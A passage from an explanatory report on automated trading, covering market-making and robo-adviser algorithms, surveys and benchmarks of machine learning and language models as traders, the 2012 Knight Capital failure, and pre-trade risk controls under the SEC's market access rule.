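Here q is the number of shares the firm holds, which is negative if it has sold borrowed shares. As before, σ is volatility and γ is risk aversion. The program then places a bid and an offer at equal distances from the reservation price. The distance depends on volatility, the time left, and how quickly trades become less frequent as quotes move away from the mid-price.

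The paper's settings are a mid-price of $100 at the start of the session, a σ of 2 and a γ of 0.1. With no inventory, the program bids $99.15 and offers at $100.85. After it buys two shares, the reservation price drops to $99.20 and the quotes to $98.35 and $100.05. The offer is now very close to the mid-price and the bid is far below it, so in the model the firm sells about eleven times as often as it buys. The program adjusts its quotes without making any forecast, and if it were short two shares, it would shift them up by the same amount.

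In 1,000 simulated sessions, Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this rule with one that always centres its quotes on the mid-price. The inventory rule earned slightly less on average ($65.0 against $68.4), but the standard deviation of its profit was about half as large ($6.6 against $12.7). With γ ten times higher, the inventory rule's average profit fell by about half, to $31.4. Someone at the firm has to choose γ, just as someone has to choose λ in the execution model.

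The simulation is simpler than a real market. Prices move at random, the firm can sell whatever is left at the mid-price when the session ends, and none of its customers know anything it doesn't. The fund selling 100,000 shares of B may well know something, or at least will keep selling. *Performative Market Making* (2025) shows that managing inventory this way can also move the price and expose the firm to new risk. In practice, firms also set a maximum inventory, which is included in a version of the model without a closing time.

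### From questionnaire to rebalance

A robo-adviser does far less calculation. It scores a new client's questionnaire answers. Suppose she scores 8 out of 10 for the losses she can afford but 6 for the losses she can tolerate. A cautious firm looks up the lower score in a table its investment staff wrote. For a 6, the table might give 50% in a fund of American shares, 20% in foreign shares and 30% in bonds. The staff may have used a Markowitz optimiser to build the table, but the program only reads from it.

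She deposits $40,000, so she starts with $20,000, $8,000 and $12,000 in the three funds. The firm has also set a threshold, for example that the program trades only when a fund is more than five percentage points from its target. If American shares rise 15% and bonds fall 5% while foreign shares stay flat, American shares make up 54.2% of the account, and the program does nothing. If American shares rise 25% instead, the account is worth $44,400 and their weight is 56.3%, so the program rebalances:

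| Fund | Before | Target | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shares | $25,000 | $22,200 | Sell $2,800 |
| Foreign shares | $8,000 | $8,880 | Buy $880 |
| Bonds | $11,400 | $13,320 | Buy $1,920 |

If she deposited another $2,000 that day, the program could put it all into the two funds below target and sell only $1,800 of American shares, which might also reduce her tax bill. A narrower threshold would keep her closer to the chosen mix but require more trading, while a wider one would let her account drift into more risk than she agreed to. The weakest input is probably the questionnaire, because people answering it in a calm year don't know how they will feel in a crash.

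### How autonomous the systems are

The table below shows who usually makes each decision. Contracts differ, and firms publish little about what their systems are allowed to do.

| | Systematic fund | Execution algorithm | Market maker | Robo-adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The fund's managers, within what they promised investors | The client | The firm | The client, through her answers |
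| Who sets the permitted instruments? | Managers | The client, order by order | The firm | The firm's investment staff |
| Who sets the strategy? | The fund's researchers | The client picks a type that the broker designed | The firm's developers | The firm's investment staff |
| Who sets the size? | The program, within limits | The client sets the total, the program the pieces | The program, within inventory limits | The program, from the target weights and the balance |
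| Who sets the limits? | Managers, brokers and lenders | The client and the broker | The firm, its clearing firm and exchanges | The firm |
| Can it change its own rules? | No, though it may update its estimates | No, though it may adapt to the market | No, though it updates its estimates constantly | No |
| Can it move money out of the account? | No | No | No | Only when the client asks, apart from fees |

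These systems are autonomous in the narrow sense that they send orders without a person approving each one. A market maker couldn't work any other way. But in all four cases, people choose the goal, the instruments, the strategy and the limits. A machine's "decision" to sell 100,000 shares of B is a calculation whose inputs people chose. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) similarly defines execution algorithms as trading "a predefined amount" according to the user's instructions.

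Setting limits doesn't put people in control of the trades either. The managers who capped turnover at 10% never judged whether selling B was a good idea. Their cap only limited the sale, good or bad, to $5 million. Limits can also be loose. The leverage cap of 3 in one example in *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* would let a $50 million fund hold positions worth $150 million. And a program that can't withdraw money can still lose a lot of it through bad trades, which is how Knight Capital nearly collapsed.

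In the models above, updating an estimate is clearly different from changing a rule. When volatility rises, the Avellaneda-Stoikov formula widens the quotes by an amount that anyone can calculate from the formula. The distinction is less clear when a fund retrains a machine-learning forecast on last month's prices, because the same inputs can then produce different orders even though nobody has changed the code. People still decide when to retrain the model, on which data, and whether to use the new version, but they may not be able to predict what it will buy.

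## Where machine learning chooses investments and where it only executes trades

How much a retrained model can change a fund's trades depends on what the model controls. Machine learning means fitting a model to past data instead of writing its rules by hand. The $50 million fund could use it in three ways in its sale of 100,000 shares of B.

When a fund has already decided to sell shares, its broker's algorithm might use a learned model to time the sale by predicting volume over the next few minutes, or to pick a venue for each of the smaller orders that make up the sale. A bad prediction costs little because the decision to sell has already been made. If the fund gets 0.1% less for its shares, it loses $5,000 on a $5 million sale.

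Machine learning could supply one forecast among many. Suppose the fund averages ten signals, only one of them from a learned model. If that model's forecast for share A rises by one percentage point, the average rises by a tenth of a point, and without a cap on turnover the optimiser moves about $1.4 million from share B to share A.

A learned model could instead choose the portfolio. If it supplies the only forecast, the same one-point rise moves $13.9 million. Some models skip the optimiser and produce the holdings or the investment rules directly. People can still cap the positions, but no other forecast reduces the effect of the model's mistakes.

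The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body that writes good-practice standards for wholesale markets, uses a slightly different scale in *AI in Trading* (2026). It divides AI uses into support tools, such as software that reads client messages; input modules, such as price and volume forecasts; and system logic, such as a router that chooses the trading venue for an order. Practitioners cited input modules most often. The scale ranks uses by how close the model is to the market, not by how much money depends on it.

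### What the surveys counted

No published survey measures how much money learned models control. The available ones count firms, applications or opinions.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of 118 firms already used AI. Of their AI applications, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. The sample consisted of 50 UK banks, 18 international banks, 19 insurers and 31 other firms, from fund managers to payment companies. The survey counted a fraud filter the same as a trading model, and the largest group of applications, 22%, was in operations and IT. The 2% therefore describes British finance in general, mostly banking, and doesn't show how much trading or investment runs without people. A new survey was open until 31 July 2026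 (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), but its results don't seem to be out yet.

For an October 2024 report, International Monetary Fund staff collected detailed answers about markets from 27 organisations working on AI, including fund managers, banks and academics, and also consulted ten supervisors. The staff concluded that firms mostly used advanced AI to produce a signal for an existing system, with a person often making the final decision. Every participant expected people to stay involved for another three to five years, especially in large decisions about where to put capital. The group was small and already worked with AI, and its forecast was an opinion.

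Estimates of machine learning use can depend heavily on wording. The same IMF report cites a Dutch regulator's finding that trading firms on the Euronext exchange used machine learning "implicitly or explicitly" in 80 to 100% of their algorithms. That wording would include an algorithm that people wrote entirely except for one learned volume estimate.

Later evidence is consistent with the IMF's, but it is limited. In February 2026 the FMSB still saw no trading AI that worked without human supervision, and it understood that firms didn't use generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, to trade directly. It described one currency dealer's system, though, in which language models turn news into signals several steps before any order is placed. The FMSB's review draws on discussions with its members and gives no sample size or percentages. Those members also have an interest in its conclusion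 that AI in trading doesn't clearly need separate rules.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but "that could change quickly" (Breeden, 2026). Her source is the FMSB review, so the speech is not independent evidence.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a survey of 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 52% of finance firms were adopting AI agents, or "agentic AI". This included 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had gone further.

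Firms volunteered for the survey and reported on themselves, and more than a third had fewer than 50 employees. The researchers warn that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. The question about agents covered any purpose, including customer service and software. On a separate question, 106 firms, about two in five of those that answered, said they were at least piloting some kind of AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence". That label could cover a tool that summarises research as well as one that places orders, and the report doesn't show how many of the 106 used agents for it.

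The Cambridge figure of 52% is a share of firms, while the Bank of England's 2% is a share of AI applications, so both could be accurate even if they were from the same year. A bank with fifty AI applications, one of them a pilot agent, counts as an adopter in the Cambridge figure. In the Bank of England's figure, that agent would be 2% of the bank's applications, and only if it made decisions with no human oversight.

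### What named firms disclose

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, is probably the clearest case of machine learning making money at scale. It says that its models forecast prices for more than 50,000 instruments and that it trades about $250 billion a day. It trades its own capital, and its audited UK accounts for 2024 show a profit of more than £1 billion. The accounts don't show how much of that profit came from better forecasts and how much from speed, size or client relationships. The forecasts are mostly short-term, so XTX is more like a market maker than a fund that picks companies to own for years.

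Man Group, a listed London fund manager, has used machine learning in some funds for about a decade. In 2025 it described a system called AlphaGPT, which uses language models to propose trading signals, write the code for them and test them on past data. The committee that approves human researchers' signals must also approve these, so the models widen the search for ideas but people still decide which ones to trade. Man's audited accounts report its assets and fees, which don't show how well AlphaGPT works.

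AQR, the American quantitative investment manager, was cautious about machine learning for years. Its co-founder Cliff Asness said in 2025 that the firm now relies on it more, including to weight its signals. AQR's multistrategy fund returned 19.6% that year, according to an unnamed person quoted in NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026). That return is for the whole fund, so it's impossible to tell from it whether machine learning helped.

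High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative manager whose founder also started the AI company DeepSeek, says it moved nearly all of its trading to AI models in 2017. It apologised to investors for heavy losses at the end of 2021, and said its models had picked shares well but timed the trades badly. A Chinese data firm put the average return of High-Flyer's funds at about 57% for 2025. Both years are consistent with models that take large risks, but it is hard to judge the models' skill without a record of the whole period.

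### Bridgewater's machine-learning fund

Bridgewater, an American hedge fund manager with about $102 billion, has given the fullest description of a fund in which learned models choose the portfolio. Fortune (2024) reported that it tested the strategy from late 2023 with about $100 million of its main fund, Pure Alpha. It then opened a separate fund to clients in 2024. Bridgewater states in its risk disclosure that its "artificial investment associate", or AIA, generates the strategy's investment logic. The company will let AI tools make allocation decisions directly once it has determined that this use, and its oversight of the tools, fits its obligations to the strategy. It also warns that the tools' outputs "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error".

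This puts the fund at the far end of the scale, although it's unclear from the disclosure how often people overrule the models. The FMSB's finding that nobody runs fully autonomous trading can still be true, because a model can write the investment logic while the orders remain subject to human supervision and ordinary controls.

On its marketing page *AIA Labs*, Bridgewater claims that its systems manage billions of dollars and generate alpha, meaning returns beyond what market risk explains. It publishes no audited record there to support this. The same page introduces a June 2026 research note in which the lab's staff report that even the simplest parts of an investor's job are "surprisingly difficult" for language models.

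The returns reported in the press come from unnamed sources. According to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* (1 October 2026), the AIA fund manages over $4.5 billion, less than 5% of Bridgewater's assets.

| | AIA fund | Pure Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2026 to late September | 16.4% | 18.4% |
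| Per year since late 2023 | 13.2% | Not given |

The AIA fund made money in every period but never beat the fund that people run with the help of rules. Its record starts in late 2023, as does the in-house test, so it probably includes months when the strategy traded only Bridgewater's $100 million sleeve.

The fund's return of 13% a year covers less than three years, and luck could easily produce that over so short a period. The annual figure was 11.3% in July, according to CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (2026), so one good quarter raised it by almost two points. If the fund's volatility is 10% a year, which is a guess because Bridgewater doesn't publish it, a fund with no skill would beat cash by this much about one time in fifteen. Many funds are trying, and the press writes mostly about the ones that do well.

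The S&P 500 is an imperfect yardstick for the AIA fund. The index rose about 60% before dividends over the same period, while the fund gained about 41%. But a macro fund trades bonds, currencies and commodities as well as shares, and mainly tries to make money when shares don't. Someone who already holds plenty of shares might reasonably prefer the 41% if it really comes from different risks.

### Funds the public can check

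Exchange-traded funds publish their prices every day, so anyone can check the performance of the few that let AI pick their shares. By the IMF's count, these funds held less than $1 billion in total in 2024. The best known (ticker AIEQ) started in October 2017 with IBM's Watson system choosing American shares. By the end of 2025 it had fallen far behind an S&P 500 index fund. Its fee of 0.75% a year explains only a small part of the gap.

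Research on mutual funds is slightly more favorable to AI. Chen and Ren (2022) found that AI-powered funds didn't beat the market but did beat comparable funds with human managers, partly because of lower trading costs. This may be due more to the poor results of human managers, most of whom trail the index after fees, than to any skill of the AI. The sample was also small, and none of the funds used anything like a current language model.

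### Language models as traders

Since 2025, several groups have tested language models as traders. The natural comparison is buy-and-hold, which means buying the same assets at the start and keeping them.

FINSABER, a 2025 project by Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma, retested strategies that had performed well in earlier papers. Those papers had typically used a handful of well-known shares over a few months. FINSABER tested the strategies on more than 100 shares over periods of up to two decades and deducted commissions. Most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

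StockBench gave each model a simulated account to trade shares in 20 large American companies, with daily prices and news from March to June 2025. This period came after the models' training, so they couldn't have learned its prices beforehand. Most models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, struggled to beat buy-and-hold, though several showed some promise in returns or in limiting losses. LiveTradeBench ran 21 models for 50 days on live data from American shares and the prediction market Polymarket. Models that ranked high on a popular chatbot leaderboard didn't trade better than the rest.

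In October 2025, Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures with leverage and real fees. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22% and DeepSeek's model 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%, and the six accounts together had shrunk from $60,000 to about $43,000. A week before the end, DeepSeek's account had been worth more than double its starting amount, so the result depended on the closing date.

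| Test | Period | Market | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINSABER | Up to 20 years of past data | More than 100 US shares | Simulated | Earlier gains over buy-and-hold mostly vanished |
| StockBench | March–June 2025 | 20 US shares | Simulated | Most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days in 2025 | US shares and Polymarket | Simulated | Chatbot ranking didn't predict returns |
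| Alpha Arena | October–November 2025 | Cryptocurrency futures | Real, $10,000 each | Two of six models made money |

FINSABER provides the strongest evidence of the four because it covers both rising and falling markets. The other three tests are too short to separate skill from luck. All four used models that their makers have since replaced with much better ones, so poor results in 2025 are weak evidence about a model from late 2026. The results are better evidence about testing methods, since most of the apparent gains shrank in longer tests.

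### Why markets are hard to learn

A model that predicts whether a share will rise tomorrow does well to be right 51% of the time, while a model that labels photographs of cats can be right 99% of the time. If the share model gains 1% when it is right and loses 1% when it is wrong, its average gain at 51% accuracy is 0.02% a trade. A two-cent spread on a $10 share costs 0.2%, ten times that gain.

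Such a small edge is also hard to tell from luck. After N independent trades, the average result is about 0.02 × √N standard errors above zero. It takes 10,000 trades to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. A fast market maker can make that many trades in a day, and it earns the spread instead of paying it. A fund that makes 20 independent decisions a month needs almost 42 years. This is probably the main reason learned models have spread faster in execution and short-term forecasting than in choosing portfolios.

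Markets also change. Most statistical learning assumes that examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter and future ones will resemble past ones. Photographs of cats come close to meeting this assumption. But a bond model trained on the 2010s, when interest rates in rich countries were near zero, had almost no examples resembling 2022, when central banks raised rates quickly. Bridgewater gives this as a reason to build models that reason about causes, though that alone doesn't show that its models can do so.

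Competition is a separate problem, one that image recognition doesn't have. If a model learns that a certain kind of share tends to rise on Tuesdays, the fund buys on Monday, which pushes up Monday's price and leaves less to gain. Once other funds find the same pattern, it disappears. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* argues that when every investor has the same information, returns have to come from "differentiated judgment and taste". Bridgewater has an interest in saying this because it sells its own judgment, but the logic is sound. It also suggests that a fund can't expect much of an edge from a language model that its competitors can rent for the same price.

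A backtest simulates how a strategy would have done on past data. Anyone who tests 100 worthless rules this way will find about five that pass a 5% significance test by luck, and a program that writes its own signals can try thousands. Researchers can correct for this if they record every attempt, but they often report only the best one.

Language models can contaminate backtests in a new way. The training data of a model trained on text up to the end of 2024 includes reports that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023, so a backtest in which it "predicts" 2023 may only test its memory. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu showed in 2025 that language models could recall exact past values of economic and market data, and that telling them to ignore later information didn't reliably help. Careful firms keep databases that record when each figure became public as well as the date it describes, which stops a backtest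 from using a number too early but can't remove what a model learned in training. Testing only on dates after the training data ends solves the problem, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a clean test of the newest one can cover only a few months.

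## How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The program at fault was SMARS, an order router that split customers' parent orders into child orders, as a simple execution algorithm does. SMARS made no forecasts, so the loss differed from those a fund can suffer when its learned model forecasts wrongly.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, and SMARS alone accounted for at least 1%. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the fullest account of the failure. Knight consented to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's annual report also attributes the failure to an installation of trading software and reports nearly the same loss.

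### An old program behind a reused flag

On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a new way to trade private investors' orders. The SEC had approved the plan only four weeks earlier. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part.

Knight's developers started the new code with a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code handles it. They reused one that had once started an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a flagged order could still start it. The developers meant to delete Power Peg when they installed the new code, but reusing the flag was safe only if the deletion worked on every server.

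Power Peg originally used a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, after it had stopped using Power Peg, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's code and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, any order that started Power Peg would have made it keep sending child orders after the parent was complete, but no order started it for seven years.

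Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The same flag would now start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, where it was still installed.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when Knight received some flagged orders for pre-market trading. Before 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails, each naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the market opened.

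When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server bought them and then kept buying, because another part of Knight's system recorded that the order was complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Each customer order produced an average of nearly 19,000 trades, or seven a second. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each child order would probably have found nothing wrong.

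The customers had their shares, so the excess belonged to Knight. It collected in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. When the market opened, senior staff saw the account growing on PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk. But PMON only displayed positions after the trades had happened and couldn't block orders. It also sent no automatic alerts and didn't show limits, so staff had to remember that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million. Heavy trading delayed the screen and made its figures inaccurate. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the excess was coming from.

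Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. The firm had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a system. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because the latest change seemed the most likely cause. This made the problem worse. The previous version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so more of them now started the old program on those servers too.

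### The speed of the loss

Knight ended with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which it didn't want, and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, which it would have to buy back. The two sides nearly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost little. Much of the loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices, because its orders had pushed up the shares it now had to sell and pushed down those it had to buy back.

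Together the two sides come to $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, the figures are:

| | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 89,000 | 1,480 |
| Unwanted positions | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

At that pace the 33 Account passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. It ended up more than 3,300 times over it.

The pace was probably uneven, because removing the good code partway through made matters worse. The SEC doesn't say when Knight removed it. If Knight did so after 30 minutes and all eight servers then sent orders at the same rate, the earlier pace would have been about $44 million a minute. Even at that pace, the account would have reached its limit in under three seconds.

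Published figures for the loss differ slightly. Knight first put it at $440 million. Knight Capital Group's 2012 annual report (*Form 10-K*) gives a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives $461.1 million. A loss of $460 million was about 6.9% of the $6.65 billion in positions Knight had built up.

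### What each missing control would have changed

Most of Knight's controls applied before orders reached SMARS. Its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally all checked for erroneous orders, and the 212 orders passed because they contained no errors.

One control did apply to the child orders, preventing SMARS from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer at the time the parent order arrived, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid. But it didn't cover orders that Knight received before the market opened and that were meant for the exchange's opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders. Strategies in one of Knight's trading groups stopped automatically when their losses reached a limit, but Knight had not given SMARS a similar shutdown.

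The SEC judged that any of the first three controls below could have revealed or prevented the fault. The dollar estimates are calculated from the even pace above.

| Missing control | When it would have acted | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Retest of Power Peg after the counter moved | 2005 | Staff could have found that the program no longer stopped |
| Second person to check the installation | Before 1 August | Staff could have found the missed server |
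| Alerts based on the rejected-order e-mails | From 8:01 a.m. | Staff could have fixed the server before the open |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | First seconds of trading | The excess orders would have shown up at once, and an automatic stop could have kept the loss tiny |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocks new orders | Seconds or minutes, depending on the limit | A $500 million limit would have stopped trading in under four minutes, with a loss of about $35 million |
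| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Once staff saw the positions | Disconnecting after five minutes would have left $740 million of positions and a loss of about $51 million |

The two loss estimates assume that every dollar of stock cost Knight the same 6.9 cents to get rid of. Smaller positions would have moved prices less, so the losses would probably have been lower than estimated.

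A capital limit is the most valuable control in the table because it works whatever the cause, while retesting, a second check and better alerts all rely on someone noticing a particular mistake. But the limit has to check orders before they are sent. Knight's position limits didn't count orders it had sent that hadn't yet traded. With an automatic stop running on ten-second-old figures, Knight would have taken on about $25 million of positions before the stop acted and lost roughly $1.7 million, which it could easily have survived.

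### Effects on other traders

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

*Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) uses the failure to study what happens when a large trader buys and sells for no economic reason. Shares that Knight bought rose by about 4% during the 45 minutes, and shares it sold short fell by about as much. A fund that bought $1 million of a rising stock at the peak would have overpaid by roughly $40,000. Prices and spreads took a day to return to normal, but large institutions' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week.

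The disturbance also reached options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that option spreads on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. Firms that make markets in options usually hedge by trading the shares, so they widen their spreads when they can't tell what the hedge will cost.

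Knight said the next day that its clients "were not negatively affected", according to DatacenterDynamics. That may be true of its own customers, whose orders it filled. The SEC found that Knight's orders caused some other traders to get worse prices and others to get better ones.

### The rescue and the merger with Getco

Knight had enough equity on paper to absorb the loss. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) shows equity of $1.5 billion at the end of June, of which the loss took about 31%. But the firm had only $365 million in cash, and $433 million of its assets were goodwill and other intangibles, which it couldn't quickly use to pay a debt. In a notice about the rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that the loss had depleted its capital and that customers and trading partners had then lost confidence, causing a liquidity crisis that threatened its survival. Its shares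 lost about three-quarters of their value within two days.

Knight asked the SEC to cancel some of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, protested that "by any definition this was an error" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). He was right, but cancelling the trades would have taken money from people who had dealt with Knight in good faith.

Knight also turned down a $500 million loan from Citadel, a competitor, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Bloomberg report. It chose $400 million from a group led by the investment bank Jefferies, which included the trading firm Getco and TD Ameritrade, a broker that sent customers' orders to Knight. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that the investors would receive preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Full conversion would add about 267 million shares to the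 fewer than 98 million already outstanding, leaving existing owners with about 27% of the company. After fees, Knight received $359.5 million.

Knight won back customers faster than its shareholders recovered their money. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reported that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% in August. Knight said volumes in its electronic execution business were close to their old level by the end of September. In December it agreed to merge with Getco, and on 1 July 2013 the two became KCG Holdings.

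### A rule already in force

Knight was already breaking a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. Most of the rule applied from July 2011 and the rest from that November.

Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the first deadline and concluded that they were good enough. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned or that PMON couldn't block orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires. He believed he was certifying that the controls met the rule, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC called this wording an unintentional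 drafting error.

Knight had also received a smaller warning. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the resulting automatic quotes lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

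In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the rule. KCG, the merged company that by then owned Knight, bore the penalty.

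## Checks and off switches inside trading firms

Knight had no automatic control that compared SMARS's outgoing orders with what the firm could afford before they reached the exchanges. Many trading firms now have such a control, a gateway program that runs pre-trade checks on every order before it leaves the firm's systems. A check can impose a hard block, which a trader can't override, or a soft block, which is a warning the trader can dismiss.

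### One order through the gateway

Suppose a small trading firm's program tries to buy 300 shares of a company whose mid-price is $10.00. The limits in this example are invented, but the types of check are standard.

The gateway first compares the order's price with a reference price. If the reference price is $10 and the price collar is 5%, the gateway rejects any bid above $10.50, including a bid of $100.10 from a program that misplaced the decimal point in $10.01. The collar can't catch other mistakes in orders priced within the limit. If the data feed freezes, the reference price can go out of date, and the collar may then reject good orders or pass bad ones.

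The next check limits the size of each order. A cap of 10,000 shares and $100,000 blocks the order when someone types a dollar amount into the box for shares. Firms need both limits, because 10,000 shares of a $3,000 stock cost $30 million. The cap doesn't stop a large mistake made up of small orders, as Knight's was.

A duplicate test looks for repeated small orders. It might reject the eleventh order within a second with the same share, side, price and size. A faulty program that varies the size slightly each time would get past it. A market maker's program legitimately sends repeated orders all day, so the firm may have to set the threshold so high that the test rarely catches anything.

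The gateway also counts messages, including cancellations. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which introduced its market access rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A cap of 100 messages a second would reduce that to $72 million, still far more than a small firm could pay for.

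A position limit applies to the shares a firm already holds plus those it would buy if its open orders traded. Suppose the limit is 50,000 shares of one company, and the firm holds 30,000 and has bids for another 19,800 waiting in the book. A new order for 300 shares would take the total to 50,100, so the gateway rejects it. A check that ignored the waiting bids would count only 30,300 shares and let the order through. Position limits don't catch errors spread over many companies. A limit of 50,000 shares in each of 154 stocks priced at $10 allows $77 million of purchases.

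The firm-wide capital threshold addresses this by adding up the positions and open orders of every program. The result depends on whether the firm subtracts sales from purchases or adds the two together. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly balanced, so the first method would have given about $350 million and the second $6.65 billion.

A firm-wide limit is also difficult to apply quickly. If eight servers each compare their own orders with a $20 million limit, the firm can reach $160 million before all of them stop. If they all check one central counter, every order has to wait for an answer. The firm can give each server an eighth of the limit, but then a busy server may stop trading while the others are still below their share.

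The kill switch is the last resort. It stops a system's trading at once and cancels its open orders, and it works even on faults that nobody anticipated. But it leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and it can cancel orders that were protecting the firm. A market maker that has just bought 50,000 shares and is halfway through selling futures against them would be left with half its hedge. Unless the switch is automatic, someone also has to decide to use it, often with poor information and knowing that a false alarm could lose the firm a day's trading.

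### The market access rule, part by part

US brokers must have most of these checks under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke. The SEC was particularly worried about "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without any pre-trade checks. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until afterwards. The SEC repeated an estimate that naked access made up 38% of US share volume. The estimate came from Aite Group, the consultancy that also produced one of the doubtful figures for high-frequency trading. A broker that commented on the proposal gave a range of 10% to 38%.

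The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), has six parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Defines market access, which covers trading on an exchange as a member and on an alternative trading system as a subscriber |
| (b) | Requires brokers with market access to set up, document and maintain controls on its risks |
| (c) | Lists the financial and regulatory controls |
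| (d) | Requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of them |
| (e) | Requires a review at least once a year and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |
| (f) | Lets the SEC grant exemptions |

Under part (c), the financial controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders that have the wrong price or size or look like duplicates. The regulatory controls must stop people from trading securities they are barred from, limit access to authorised people, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades.

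Part (d) ended the practice of relying on a customer's promise that it had its own checks. A broker can't hand over the financial controls. It can hand over some regulatory controls by written contract, but only to a customer that is itself a registered broker, and the original broker remains responsible for them.

The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and controls "reasonably designed" to work, without setting any numbers. That makes sense because a limit that suits Citadel Securities would be useless for a firm with $5 million. But it also means that a broker can have every required control and set the limits too high to stop much. The rule doesn't mention kill switches or specify how firms should test new code, and Knight had trouble with both.

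### What regulators added after 2012

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading systems to test their computer systems, keep backups and report serious failures. It doesn't cover brokers, so it wouldn't have applied to Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

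FINRA focused on firms' staff and procedures. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists a 2015 notice on how firms should supervise algorithmic trading and a 2016 notice on a rule requiring people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register. Registration makes those developers personally answerable to FINRA.

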